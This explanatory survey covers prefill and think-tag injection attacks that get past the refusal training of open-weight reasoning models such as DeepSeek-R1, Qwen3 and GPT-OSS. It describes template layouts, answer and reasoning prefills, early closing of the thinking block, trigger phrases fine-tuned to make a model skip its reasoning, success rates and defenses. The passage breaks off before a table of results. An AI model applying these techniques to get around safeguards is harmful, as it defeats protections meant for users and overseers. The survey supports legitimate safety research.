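# Prefilling and think-tag injection against open-weight reasoning models

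## What prefilling is and who can do it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and let people use them through an app or a programming interface. Others publish their models' trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. These are called open-weight models. Many open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 are also reasoning models, which write out their reasoning, called the reasoning trace, before they answer. Research on this subject often uses three model families: DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek; Qwen3, from Alibaba; and GPT-OSS, the pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025.

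In prefilling, whoever runs the model writes the first words of its output, and the model has to continue from them. This is an easy way around the training that developers use to make models refuse harmful requests. With a reasoning model, the prefilled words can go in the reasoning trace, the answer, or both. The person running the model can also end the reasoning before it starts.

### Writing one token at a time

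Models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special markers. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If $x$ stands for the request and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ for the tokens of the response, the probability of the token at step $t$ is

$$P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

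where $M$ is the model and $y_{<t}$ means all the output so far. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define prefilling in the same notation. The attacker chooses the first $k$ tokens, written $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, and the model's first free choice is

$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}).$$

Prefilling doesn't change the model. Ordinarily, the probability of a response is a product with one factor per token, so a response with a very unlikely opening is itself very unlikely, however natural the rest is. A prefill sets the first $k$ factors to one and leaves the later ones unchanged. Suppose someone asks in English for a poem about the ocean and prefills the first three words in French. The model would hardly ever have begun that way, but it will probably continue in French. A prefill can bypass refusals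 in the same way. Safety training raises the probability of refusal words directly after a harmful request, as Struppek and colleagues explain, and a prefilled agreeable opening makes the model start generating after that point.

Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, state the rule in more detailed notation. They number every position in the full text the model reads, including the markers around the request and the one that opens the model's turn. The response begins at position $p$, the attacker fills $k$ positions, and free generation starts at $p+k$. Because prefilling leaves the request unchanged, a researcher can run the same request with and without the prefilled words and attribute any systematic difference to them.

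Models also keep no memory of what they have written. Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, point out that a conversation only seems continuous because the software resubmits all the earlier messages each time. A model's "previous output" is therefore whatever text is in the place reserved for it. Tokens don't record who wrote them, so only the wording can hint that the text came from someone else.

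### How a template lays out the request, the reasoning and the answer

That reserved place exists because of the chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that turns a conversation into the single text the model reads. The table shows one harmless request, "Write a poem about the ocean", in three templates, with the special tokens described in words. The request comes from *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), which uses it to illustrate the Qwen3 template. The DeepSeek-R1 layout follows *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), and the GPT-OSS layout follows OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

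| Part of the text | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3, reasoning on | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | A user marker, then the sentence | A marker that opens the user's message, the sentence, a marker that ends it | A start marker with the role "user", the sentence, an end marker |
| Start of the model's turn | An assistant marker and the opening think tag | A marker that opens the assistant's message | A start marker with the role "assistant" |
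| Reasoning | The trace, then the closing think tag | The opening think tag, the trace, the closing think tag | A message in the "analysis" channel |
| Answer | The poem | The poem | A further assistant message, in the "final" channel, with the poem |

In normal use, the software supplies the first two rows and the model writes the last two. With a prefill, the software also supplies the start of what the model would otherwise write.

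The think tags mark where the trace begins and ends, and models learn to use them in training. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, with equally weighted rewards for correct answers and for placing the reasoning between the two tags. In Qwen3 the closing tag is a single token. The sample code in Qwen's *Quickstart* searches the output for that token and treats everything before it as thinking and everything after it as the answer.

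GPT-OSS has no think tags. OpenAI trained the models on a format called harmony, which labels every message with its author and labels the model's messages with a channel as well. The analysis channel holds reasoning, the commentary channel holds calls to outside tools, and the final channel holds what the user should see. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The supplied text ends with the word "assistant", and the model then writes the channel name "analysis", a short note that it needs the weather tool, and a second message that calls the tool. The channel name is an ordinary token, so a person who controls the output can fill it in too. Common hosting software handles the formatting, so its users never see it, but OpenAI publishes the format for people who build their own software.

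### Qwen3's off-switch is a prefill

Reasoning takes time and money, and many users want to turn it off. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how they can. During training, the Qwen team mixed in examples with an empty thinking block (an opening and a closing tag with nothing between them) followed by the answer. A developer who wants no reasoning puts the same empty block at the start of the model's turn, and the model goes straight to the answer. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) reproduces the few lines of template code that do this and calls the device "a simple prefill". *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) also describes the template as prefilling an empty block in the assistant's turn. With reasoning on, the rendered text for the ocean poem is the same except that it lacks this block.

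Qwen3 also has a softer switch, a short command that the user types into the message. The model usually complies because Qwen trained it to. *Quickstart* recommends prefilling the empty block instead for developers who want to disable reasoning strictly.

A second feature, the thinking budget, limits the model's reasoning to a set number of tokens. If the trace is unfinished at that point, the software appends a first-person sentence about the user's limited time and the closing tag, and the model then answers from whatever reasoning it has. Qwen's demonstration sets the limit at 16 tokens, although Qwen recommends at least 1,024 in practice. The trace breaks off after the model has restated the question, and the program prints the trace and the inserted sentence under the label "thinking content". According to the technical report, Qwen never explicitly trained the model to answer from a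 half-finished trace, and the ability appeared once the model had learned to work both with and without reasoning.

DeepSeek uses prefilling both to turn reasoning on and to turn it off. For R1, it advises users to force every output to begin with the opening think tag, because the model sometimes produced an empty thinking block and then performed worse. For its later model V3.1, DeepSeek turns reasoning off by placing a closing think tag directly after the assistant marker, with no opening tag. Because ordinary product features depend on prefilling, a developer cannot simply forbid text in the model's turn that the model did not write.

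### Three forms of the attack

Given a request $x$, the model normally writes a reasoning trace $r$, then writes an answer $a$ from both $x$ and $r$. The three forms of attack differ in how much of $r$ and $a$ the attacker writes.

A reasoning prefill sets the opening words of $r$ and leaves the thinking block open. The model then continues the trace, closes the block and writes the answer. It may still write thousands of tokens of reasoning before the answer, so it can change course.

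In early closing, the attacker inserts the closing think tag immediately or after a few tokens, so the model answers with little or no reasoning. In GPT-OSS, the equivalent is an empty analysis message followed by the opening of the final channel. Struppek and colleagues also tried omitting the analysis message. They found that Qwen3-Next and the July 2025 versions of Qwen3 mostly kept reasoning despite an inserted closing tag. Qwen offers one of those versions as thinking-only, with no official way to turn reasoning off, which may partly explain the result.

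With a complete supplied trace, the attacker writes all of $r$, closes the block and leaves the answer to the model:

$$a \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{r}).$$

The attacker can also add an answer prefill, which fixes the first $j$ tokens of the answer, so that the model's first free choice comes later still:

$$a_{j+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{r}, \hat{a}_{1:j}).$$

An answer prefill supplies the start of the answer, so the model can't choose a first word that begins a refusal. Brůna and colleagues built their experiment around this effect, crossing two conditions for the reasoning (supplied or not) with three for the answer (no opening, a stock opening, or an opening that fits the request). Where a service offered no field for reasoning, they put the reasoning at the start of the answer, inside think tags they added themselves.

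These forms can overlap. *The Zero-Step Thinking* uses a method, meant to save tokens on ordinary questions, that fills the thinking block with one sentence saying the thinking is finished and then closes it. The method serves the same purpose as early closing, but does so by supplying a complete trace. Two papers that both report "skipping the reasoning" may have given their models different text, so it is worth checking the layout before comparing their numbers. It also matters whether reasoning was enabled. Yang and colleagues tested two Qwen models with thinking disabled throughout, so their results for those models apply only to prefilled answers, not to reasoning traces.

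### What the attacker controls

The attacker in this research runs the model and therefore controls decoding, the step-by-step production of tokens. The attacker doesn't need to train the model or compute gradients, which show how a change in the input would change the output. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, one of the strongest early attacks, repeatedly used gradients to search for a string to add to the request, which took computing power and expertise. Prefilling requires a few lines of code and knowledge of the template, which the developer publishes.

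A company that serves a model from its own machines can screen requests and responses. Struppek and colleagues note that someone who runs the model locally can switch such filters off, which leaves only the model's own tendency to refuse. OpenAI similarly notes that developers who build on GPT-OSS may have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products, and that it cannot withdraw access to weights it has released.

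Restrictions written into the template are just as easy to remove, because the template is a text file on the user's own disk. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, a community page, reports that the official template for Qwen 3.8 stops with an error if a developer tries to turn reasoning off, and offers a replacement without that restriction. The page is a weak source for what Qwen's template does, but replacing a template is ordinary.

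Someone with this much control could also edit the weights to remove refusals, so it is fair to ask how much prefilling adds. But the attack does not always require the weights. Some hosted services accept prefilled text, and the attacker Brůna and colleagues describe has only an account with such a service and knowledge of its message format. Brůna and colleagues distinguish the payload, which is the text that ends up in the model's turn, from the delivery, which is the feature that puts it there. A hosting company can turn off delivery, but the developer of an open-weight model has to make the model itself withstand the payload, because delivery happens on someone else's computer and the developer cannot turn it off.

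### Why text in the user's message is different

Most jailbreaks, or attempts to get around a model's safety training, are text that a user types, such as a role-play, a disguised question or a long argument. The template puts this text between markers that attribute it to the user, and developers can train the model to take that attribution into account. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to resolve conflicts between messages by giving system messages priority over developer messages, and developer messages priority over user messages. If a user types "you have already agreed to help," the markers attribute that claim to the user, and the model was trained on many false claims from users.

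Prefilled text comes after the assistant marker and is the beginning of a passage that the model has to finish. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks assistant text below user text, but this ranking is for resolving conflicts between instructions, and a prefill gives no instruction.

Some attacks try to get the same effect from inside the user's message. Brůna and colleagues cite one called ChatInject, which imitates the template's markers so that part of the user's text resembles an assistant turn. It has also been tried with think tags. Such attacks depend on the model treating the imitated markers as real, whereas a person who controls decoding can use the real ones.

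### How researchers score the attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful response. Some developers instead report a safety score, the share of responses judged safe. OpenAI's version, for example, is the share of GPT-OSS responses that did not break its content policies. Both measures depend heavily on the choice of requests. Without prefilling, the larger GPT-OSS model's safety score for violent wrongdoing was 1.000 on OpenAI's standard test and 0.817 on a harder set of conversations.

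An attack success rate and a safety score don't always add up to 100%. Struppek and colleagues rate how much each response would help with the harmful request on a scale from 0 to 1, and count an attack as successful only if the rating is at least 0.8. A response rated 0.4 is therefore a failed attack, though it would count as unsafe under many safety scores.

The number of attempts matters at least as much. Struppek and colleagues used 23 kinds of prefill with five variants of each, or 115 attempts per request. One of their two headline figures is the share of requests for which any of the 115 attempts succeeds. The other is the share for which at least one of the five variants of the single best kind of prefill succeeds. Even a fairly safe model that gave a harmful response on one attempt in twenty, independently each time, would have a 99.7% failure rate by the first measure. For that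 reason the team also gave the models 115 attempts per request without any prefill, and the gap between the two conditions is a better measure of prefilling's effect than either figure alone.

There are too many responses to read by hand, so another language model judges them. Yang and colleagues used a classifier made for HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Struppek and colleagues used two judge models and, for their main results, counted a success only when both agreed. They checked some judgments by hand and found a few errors in each direction, but did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct. Brůna and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash sort responses into hits, partial hits and misses. One of the researchers re-scored 100 responses and agreed with the judge on 92, with most disagreements one category apart. All 100 came from one of the experiment's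 18 combinations of model and attack, in which DeepSeek V4 Flash was judging its own responses, so the check is little evidence of how well it judged the other two models.

All three teams either hid the prefilled text from the judge or had the judge score only what the model wrote afterward. Otherwise, the attacker's words could make a response look harmful even when the model had added nothing to them.

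Evaluators of reasoning models must also choose whether the judge reads the trace, the answer or both. Struppek and colleagues placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning in DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models. Successful attacks put nearly all the harmful content in the trace, often followed by a refusal in the answer. A judge that read only the answer would have called many of those responses safe. The team counted them as successes, which is the right rule for an open-weight model because the user sees every token. If a hosted service hides the trace, the answer alone is closer to what an attacker obtains.

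The choice can also bias a comparison between attacks. Early closing leaves little or no trace, so any harmful content has to appear in the answer. A reasoning prefill can leave its harmful content in the trace and end in a refusal. Early closing will therefore look like the stronger attack if the judge reads only answers, even if both attacks drew out the same information. Length limits cause a similar problem, because a trace that uses up all the allowed tokens leaves no answer to judge.

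Reading the trace also introduces errors, because a model may spell out what is dangerous about a request before refusing it. Developers have also treated traces differently in training. DeepSeek applied its safety reward for R1 to both the reasoning and the answer, but its helpfulness reward only to the answer. OpenAI put no direct training pressure on GPT-OSS's reasoning, to keep it useful for detecting misbehavior, and warned developers that the traces may contain language that doesn't meet its safety standards. An alarming sentence in a GPT-OSS trace is therefore weaker evidence of a successful attack than the same sentence in its answer, and a judge that reads traces needs a rule for distinguishing usable help from discussion of the subject.

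## 2023 and 2024: refusals that depend on the first few words

Researchers first studied prefilling on chat models that had no reasoning trace, so every attack in this period was an answer prefill. They usually tested Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023, and Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama. Both are now long out of date, and attack success rates on them are little guide to current models. This work also produced a longer-lasting explanation, that ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats this as known.

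### Priming attacks

Struppek and colleagues credit *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) with first showing that early open-weight models were vulnerable to simple prefills. However, *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) had forced such models to begin their responses agreeably two months earlier.

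Vega's team used 485 harmful requests from the widely used AdvBench test set. They compared three conditions: no prefill, a stock phrase of agreement, and a longer opening that agreed and then began an answer. They scored the responses with Llama Guard, a classifier that labels responses safe or unsafe. The table gives the attack success rates, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | No prefill | Agreement only | Agreement and the start of an answer |
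|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | about 20% | 66.2% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.0% | 22.9% | 51.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 6.4% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 1.2% | 85.0% | 85.8% |

(The "about 20%" follows from the reported ratio of 3.3 between the two attacks on that model.)

A phrase of agreement was enough to get past Vicuna's refusals, and the longer opening added almost nothing. Llama-2 still refused in most cases after agreement alone, but complied when the opening also began the answer. Vega and colleagues suspected that differences in safety training explained the gap between the models, but did not test this.

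One of the researchers also read the Llama-2 7B responses and judged 90.9% successful with the longer opening and 35.3% with agreement alone, far more than Llama Guard had. Llama Guard had often labeled a harmful response safe because it also contained an apology, while the researcher counted any response that revealed harmful content, even if the model then refused. Neither score measured quality, and some "successful" responses were vague or possibly wrong. Preparing an opening took about a second of computing, compared with one to two hours per request for attacks like Greedy Coordinate Gradient.

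### The claim that safety training is shallow

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, June 2024) proposed a reason why a few words could bypass a model's refusals. Developers make an aligned model by taking a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and training it further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues argued that this further training makes a model safe mainly by changing its first few output tokens. They called this shallow safety alignment. The paper won one of three Outstanding Paper awards at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

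The first evidence was that refusals usually opened with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, the aligned Llama-2 7B began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Google's aligned Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

The researchers then used prefilling in the safe direction, on base models with no safety training. Without a prefill, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. Prefilling "I cannot" lowered the rates to 16.4% and 8.7%, and a slightly longer apology lowered them to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal. A developer could therefore make a model look safe by teaching it a few opening words, without changing what it would write after any other opening.

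### Comparing the models token by token

To find out whether real aligned models had taken this shortcut, the team compared each one with its base model at every position in a harmful answer. The answers came from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safety training had been undone. At position $t$, both models read the same request $x$ and the same preceding tokens $y_{<t}$, and each assigns a probability to every possible next token $v$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

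$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_v P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\log \frac{P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The divergence is zero when both models assign the same probabilities. Suppose there were only two possible tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. If the aligned model gave the refusal token a probability of 0.9 and the base model gave it 0.1, the divergence would be about 1.76. If those probabilities were 0.55 and 0.5, it would be about 0.005.

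For both Llama and Gemma, the aligned model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens than later on. Once several tokens of a harmful answer were in place, the aligned model predicted the next token much as its base model did.

Qi and colleagues traced the pattern to the training data. People who write example responses don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. In reinforcement learning, where the model is scored on responses it wrote itself, a model that almost always opens with a refusal is rarely penalized for what would follow a harmful opening. In the extreme case, a model could give the first harmful token a probability of zero and every later harmful token a probability of one. The whole harmful answer would then have a probability of zero, and the model would pass any test in which it generated its own first token, but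 it would complete the answer if an attacker prefilled that token.

The team tested this by prefilling longer and longer pieces of the harmful answers. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. Without a prefill, aligned Llama-2 7B gave harmful responses to almost none of the requests. The rate rose to 42.1% with five prefilled tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty. Most of the effect came from the first five tokens, as the theory predicts.

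Shallow alignment also accounted for other attacks. The strings that Greedy Coordinate Gradient finds usually work by making an agreeable opening more likely, which indirectly has the effect of a prefill. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, can also remove refusals quickly. With 100 harmful examples, six updates to Llama-2's parameters raised its harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were in the first few tokens. When the researchers restrained changes to the first five tokens during such fine-tuning, the final rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the restraint. This is better evidence than the divergence curve because it comes from an intervention. In the conference version, Qi and colleagues added that shallow alignment does not explain every weakness.

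### The first recovery training

If models fail because their training data contains no refusals that follow a harmful opening, a developer can add some. Qi and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests and paired each with two responses. The aligned Llama-2 7B generated the refusal, $s$, and a copy whose safety training they had removed generated the harmful answer, $h$. During training, they kept the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and replaced the rest with the refusal. The resulting text breaks off mid-thought and isn't natural English, so neither human writers nor the model would normally produce it.

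The model learned to predict only the refusal. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random length from 1 to 100 tokens. To preserve the model's usefulness, the team mixed in harmless requests $x'$ with the answers $a'$ that the model had given before. The training minimized

$$-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(s \mid x, h_{1:k})\big] \;-\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(a' \mid x')\big],$$

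where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the examples, and $\alpha$, set at 0.2, for the weight on safety.

Prefilling then succeeded on 2.8% of requests with five tokens and 4.5% with forty. The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later positions in harmful answers, as intended. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the share of responses preferred to those of an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. That is a small drop, though the test wasn't designed to detect over-refusal.

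Other attacks still worked. Greedy Coordinate Gradient's success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI and from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still produced harmful responses to 55.2% of requests, so the training offered little protection against someone willing to change the weights. The team also tested the method on only one model, and added it on top of Meta's safety training because Meta's data and methods weren't public.

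Two later groups retested recovery training on the same model. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found that it cut prefilling's success rate from 23.0% to 0.8%. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), Lyu, Cai and colleagues trained with harmful openings of exactly 50 tokens instead of varying lengths. Attacks succeeded against their model 3.8% of the time with 25 prefilled tokens, 9.0% with 50 and 20.9% with 100. They succeeded 75% to 84% of the time against a comparison model trained only on ordinary refusals. The group also inserted harmful text partway through responses that began as refusals. This succeeded 18% to 34% of the time, so the recovery training had carried over only partly to harmful text in a new place. Later work, including *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), addressed harmful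 text much deeper in a response.

These studies all attacked Llama-2 7B, and much of the difference in their starting success rates probably comes from the openings they used. Bach's team used AdvBench's stock phrases of agreement, as Vega's team had in the weaker of their two attacks, and these attacks succeeded about 20% to 35% of the time. Openings that contained part of a harmful answer succeeded much more often, at 42% to 57% in the 2024 study and 66% or 91% in Vega's, depending on who judged. The before-and-after comparison within each study is more informative than any single rate.

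### Defending through examples in the prompt

Recovery training requires access to the weights and some computing power. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead tried placing example questions and answers in the prompt before the user's request. Language models tend to imitate such examples without being trained on them.

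One study tested nine open-weight models with two kinds of example. In the first, the answer refused immediately, which shows a model how to begin but helps little when an attacker has already written the beginning. In the second, the answer began by agreeing, then said "however" and refused, the same pattern that recovery training uses. With six prefilled tokens and a language model as judge, the average attack success rate on AdvBench was 62% with no examples, 50% with plain refusals and 11% with a varied set of "however" examples.

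The defense was less effective for some models and requests than the averages suggest. Even with the better examples, the attack succeeded against Mistral 7B 63% of the time. On SorryBench, which covers a wider range of requests, the same examples lowered the average success rate across the nine models only from 57% to 40%. Xue and colleagues concluded that the defense often works only when a request resembles the examples. Combining prefilling with other jailbreaks also weakened the defense, raising the success rate against Vicuna 7B on a third test set from 10% to between 72% and 78%.

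The measured success rate also depended on the scoring method. Llama-3.1 8B often completed the agreeable sentence, repeated the request and stopped. A rule that searched for refusal words counted 73% of attacks on this model as successful on AdvBench, while the judge model, which looked for harmful content, counted 23%. The researchers also cut every response off after 65 new tokens, which left a model little room to change course.

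The main drawback was over-refusal. With the "however" examples in place, most of the models refused many more harmless requests, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Xue and colleagues show this in a plot without giving refusal rates, so the size of the increase is unclear, but they call it the main obstacle to using the method. They suggest that models rarely encounter text that agrees and then reverses itself, and so handle it badly, though they did not test this.

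Like filters, the examples are easy to remove, because whoever runs the model can delete them from the prompt. The method is therefore useful mainly to hosting companies that accept prefilled text from their customers.

### Why training would affect the first tokens most

The 2024 work showed where safety training had its effect and suggested that gaps in the training data were responsible. In November 2025, Bach and colleagues proposed a cause in the training process. Training adjusts a model's parameters by following gradients, and each token in an example contributes to the gradient. They argued that early tokens contribute more because the model predicts them from less preceding text, which gives a more direct signal, and because they influence every later prediction. Later tokens would then receive a weaker signal, so the model's predictions of them would stay closer to the base model's.

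This only partly supports the 2024 account. The team found the same decline in KL divergence in a newer Llama model, from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later. But they argued for the cause from the form of the training objective, and although they defined a measure of gradient size at each position, they published no curve of it for safety training. The closest direct measurement is in the 2024 paper, which found larger gradients on the first tokens when fine-tuning was removing Llama-2's refusals.

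In another experiment, software lowered the score of any token that the base model favored more than the aligned model did. Attacks with four prefilled tokens then succeeded 0.2% of the time, down from 47.5%. This shows that leftover base-model preferences help the attacks succeed, but not that the preferences at later positions are responsible, because the software adjusted scores at every position, including the earliest.

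Lyu and colleagues gave a more exact version of the argument in June 2026. When a model gives the correct next token a probability of $p$, the training signal on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$. A base model that has read "I cannot" can predict much of the rest of a refusal, so it has less to learn there. They proved that if the probability of each later token exceeds $1-\varepsilon$, the gradient of the model's next-token probabilities at those positions is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the model's scores respond to changes in its parameters. In two Llama base models, the average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens, but only to around 0.5. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the bound is $C$, which rules out very little. The measurements fit the argument loosely but fall well short of the theorem's assumption.

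The 2024 data explanation therefore remains the better supported of the two for prefilling. Ordinary training on a few hundred examples of refusals after a harmful opening, which had been missing from the data, largely removed the weakness in Llama-2. The gradient argument is compatible with that result, since such refusals are unlikely under the original model and so produce a strong training signal.

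*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that made models suppress harmful tokens more strongly from the 20th to the 100th position. These models also resisted prefilling better. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that a prefilled model still represented the request internally as harmful. Restoring that signal during the first half of the response brought back some refusals, but restoring it during the second half had almost no effect. Refusals may therefore depend on more than the first few tokens, although the early part of the response still matters most.

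### The question for reasoning models

Newer chat models were still vulnerable to prefilling. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested five of them and reports an average success rate of 49.6% for prefills of 5 to 25 tokens. A defense designed for other jailbreaks reduced the average to 21.7%, but prefills still succeeded more than 83% of the time on Llama-3 8B.

A reasoning model has more room to recover before it answers, but an attacker can also write in its reasoning trace, so developers later extended recovery training to traces. In an early test by Bach and colleagues, Qwen3-8B gave harmful responses to 369 of 384 requests under prefilling. It explicitly discussed safety in 145 responses, but 136 of those were still harmful, usually because the discussion came after the harmful content. The researchers had put the agreeable opening directly after the prompt, which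 gave the model no chance to think first, so the test didn't show whether reasoning before answering would prevent the weakness.

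## 2025: what happens when the thinking block is closed early

*SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), published in February, reported an early test in which DeepSeek-R1 models gave far fewer harmful responses when the software made them skip their reasoning. One might expect the reverse, because a model that skipped its reasoning would have no chance to notice that a request was harmful before answering.

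### No thinking, a little thinking and a lot

The team used six distilled versions of R1, which are smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek trained further on R1's output. The researchers changed only the trace, not the weights. In ZeroThink, the software put an empty thinking block at the start of the model's turn. In LessThink, the block held one sentence to the effect that the model could answer without much thought. In MoreThink, the software lengthened the trace by removing the closing tag whenever the model tried to close its block, sometimes adding the word "Wait". It stopped after ten removals or when the trace reached 10,000 tokens.

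The paper illustrates the settings with the question "How are you?" Normally, the model writes in its trace that it should reply in a friendly way, then offers its help. With ZeroThink, it offers its help immediately. With MoreThink, it extends the trace, adding that it is only a program and should keep its tone warm, then gives the same answer.

The harmful requests were 310 plainly worded ones from the StrongReject test set and 250 from the WildJailbreak test set that language models had disguised with tactics from real users' jailbreaks. Llama Guard judged the responses. On a trial set, it had matched human labels 88.2% of the time, more often than three other methods. The table gives the safety scores in percent, with StrongReject before the slash and WildJailbreak after it.

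| R1 model | Normal | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 19.2 / 48.8 | 95.2 / 92.8 | 71.2 / 68.4 | 31.0 / 61.2 |
| 7B | 36.4 / 49.6 | 99.7 / 89.2 | 94.2 / 64.0 | 42.2 / 52.0 |
| 8B | 46.6 / 48.8 | 99.7 / 96.8 | 98.1 / 70.8 | 61.3 / 52.0 |
| 14B | 42.8 / 54.8 | 99.7 / 97.6 | 99.4 / 81.2 | 73.2 / 57.6 |
| 32B | 50.5 / 57.2 | 99.7 / 98.8 | 99.7 / 92.4 | 76.4 / 58.8 |
| 70B | 55.3 / 67.2 | 99.7 / 98.8 | 99.7 / 94.8 | 86.9 / 73.6 |

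An empty thinking block made every model much safer on both plain and disguised requests. The gain also held over repeated attempts. When the team sampled five responses to each of 60 StrongReject requests, the share of requests for which all five were safe rose from 15.0% to 96.7% for the 7B model.

LessThink worked nearly as well on plain requests but much less well on jailbreaks, especially with the smaller models. The supplied sentence is worded as if the model will answer, which may have weakened its refusals, but testing this would require comparing several wordings. MoreThink also improved safety, but by less. Safety therefore did not fall steadily as the trace grew longer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model without a trace relies on a strong safety instinct, and that a very long trace gives it time to reconsider.

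Part of the improvement comes from the scoring, because the researchers judged the trace and the answer together, and an empty trace can't contain harmful text. But they also scored the two parts separately for the R1 family in normal use, and 36.5% of the answers alone were unsafe on StrongReject and 43.0% on WildJailbreak. With ZeroThink, no model exceeded 5% on StrongReject or 11% on WildJailbreak, so most of the improvement was real. However, the scores don't measure over-refusal, because the test sets contained only harmful requests and a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

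### What a model loses without its reasoning

*To Think or Not to Think*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, measured how much accuracy models lose when the thinking block is closed early. The researchers edited the chat template so that an empty thinking block followed every question, then gave seven open-weight models the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students. Each model skipped its reasoning on at least 90% of the problems. Output length and accuracy both fell by about 80% relative to normal. The researchers named this the unthinking vulnerability. In their simplest example, a model correctly counts three r's in "strawberry" after reasoning for about 300 tokens, but with an empty block it answers "two" in about ten tokens.

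The loss is larger on harder questions. In another experiment, the team fine-tuned eight models to skip their reasoning whenever a certain phrase appeared in the question. Seven of the eight lost between 22% and 34% of their accuracy on the easier MATH-500 problems, and the same seven lost between 71% and 90% on AIME. The team also used Greedy Coordinate Gradient to find strings that had the same effect when added to a user's message, so an attacker does not always need control of the template. These attacks harm the user by making the answers worse, and are not meant to bypass the model's refusals.

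To fix this vulnerability, Zhu and colleagues adapted the recovery training that Qi and colleagues proposed for chat models. Each training example began with a few tokens meant to skip the reasoning, followed by a complete trace. After this training, the edited template still made R1-1.5B skip its reasoning 71.2% of the time, down from 100%. Added strings did so 76.8% of the time, and the trained-in phrase 98.2%. The improvement is modest compared with what recovery training achieved on Llama-2, and it was measured on a single small model.

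The team then used the same weakness as a defense. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, checked the trace every 200 tokens and inserted the closing tag if the reasoning was becoming risky. On StrongReject, attack success fell from 81.5% to 1.9% for R1-1.5B and from 34.5% to 0.3% for R1-32B. On HarmBench, it fell from 86% to 10% and from 46% to 4%, respectively. An empty block had made the same models about as safe without any monitor. Unlike an empty block, the monitor can leave the reasoning on harmless questions intact, but it protects only hosted services.

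With different instructions, the monitor closed the block once the reasoning seemed sufficient. This shortened the output on mathematics problems by 55% to 74%, and accuracy rose slightly. The timing matters, because closing the block at the start had removed most of the models' accuracy on hard problems.

### Thinking on and off in Qwen3

The distilled R1 models had no official way to turn thinking off. Qwen3 has one, and its thinking and non-thinking modes use the same weights, so researchers can compare the two modes without differences in training affecting the results.

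*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Qwen3 on 2,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, with Llama Guard as the judge. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested four sizes on two standard sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. The figures are the percentages of harmful answers, first with thinking off and then with it on.

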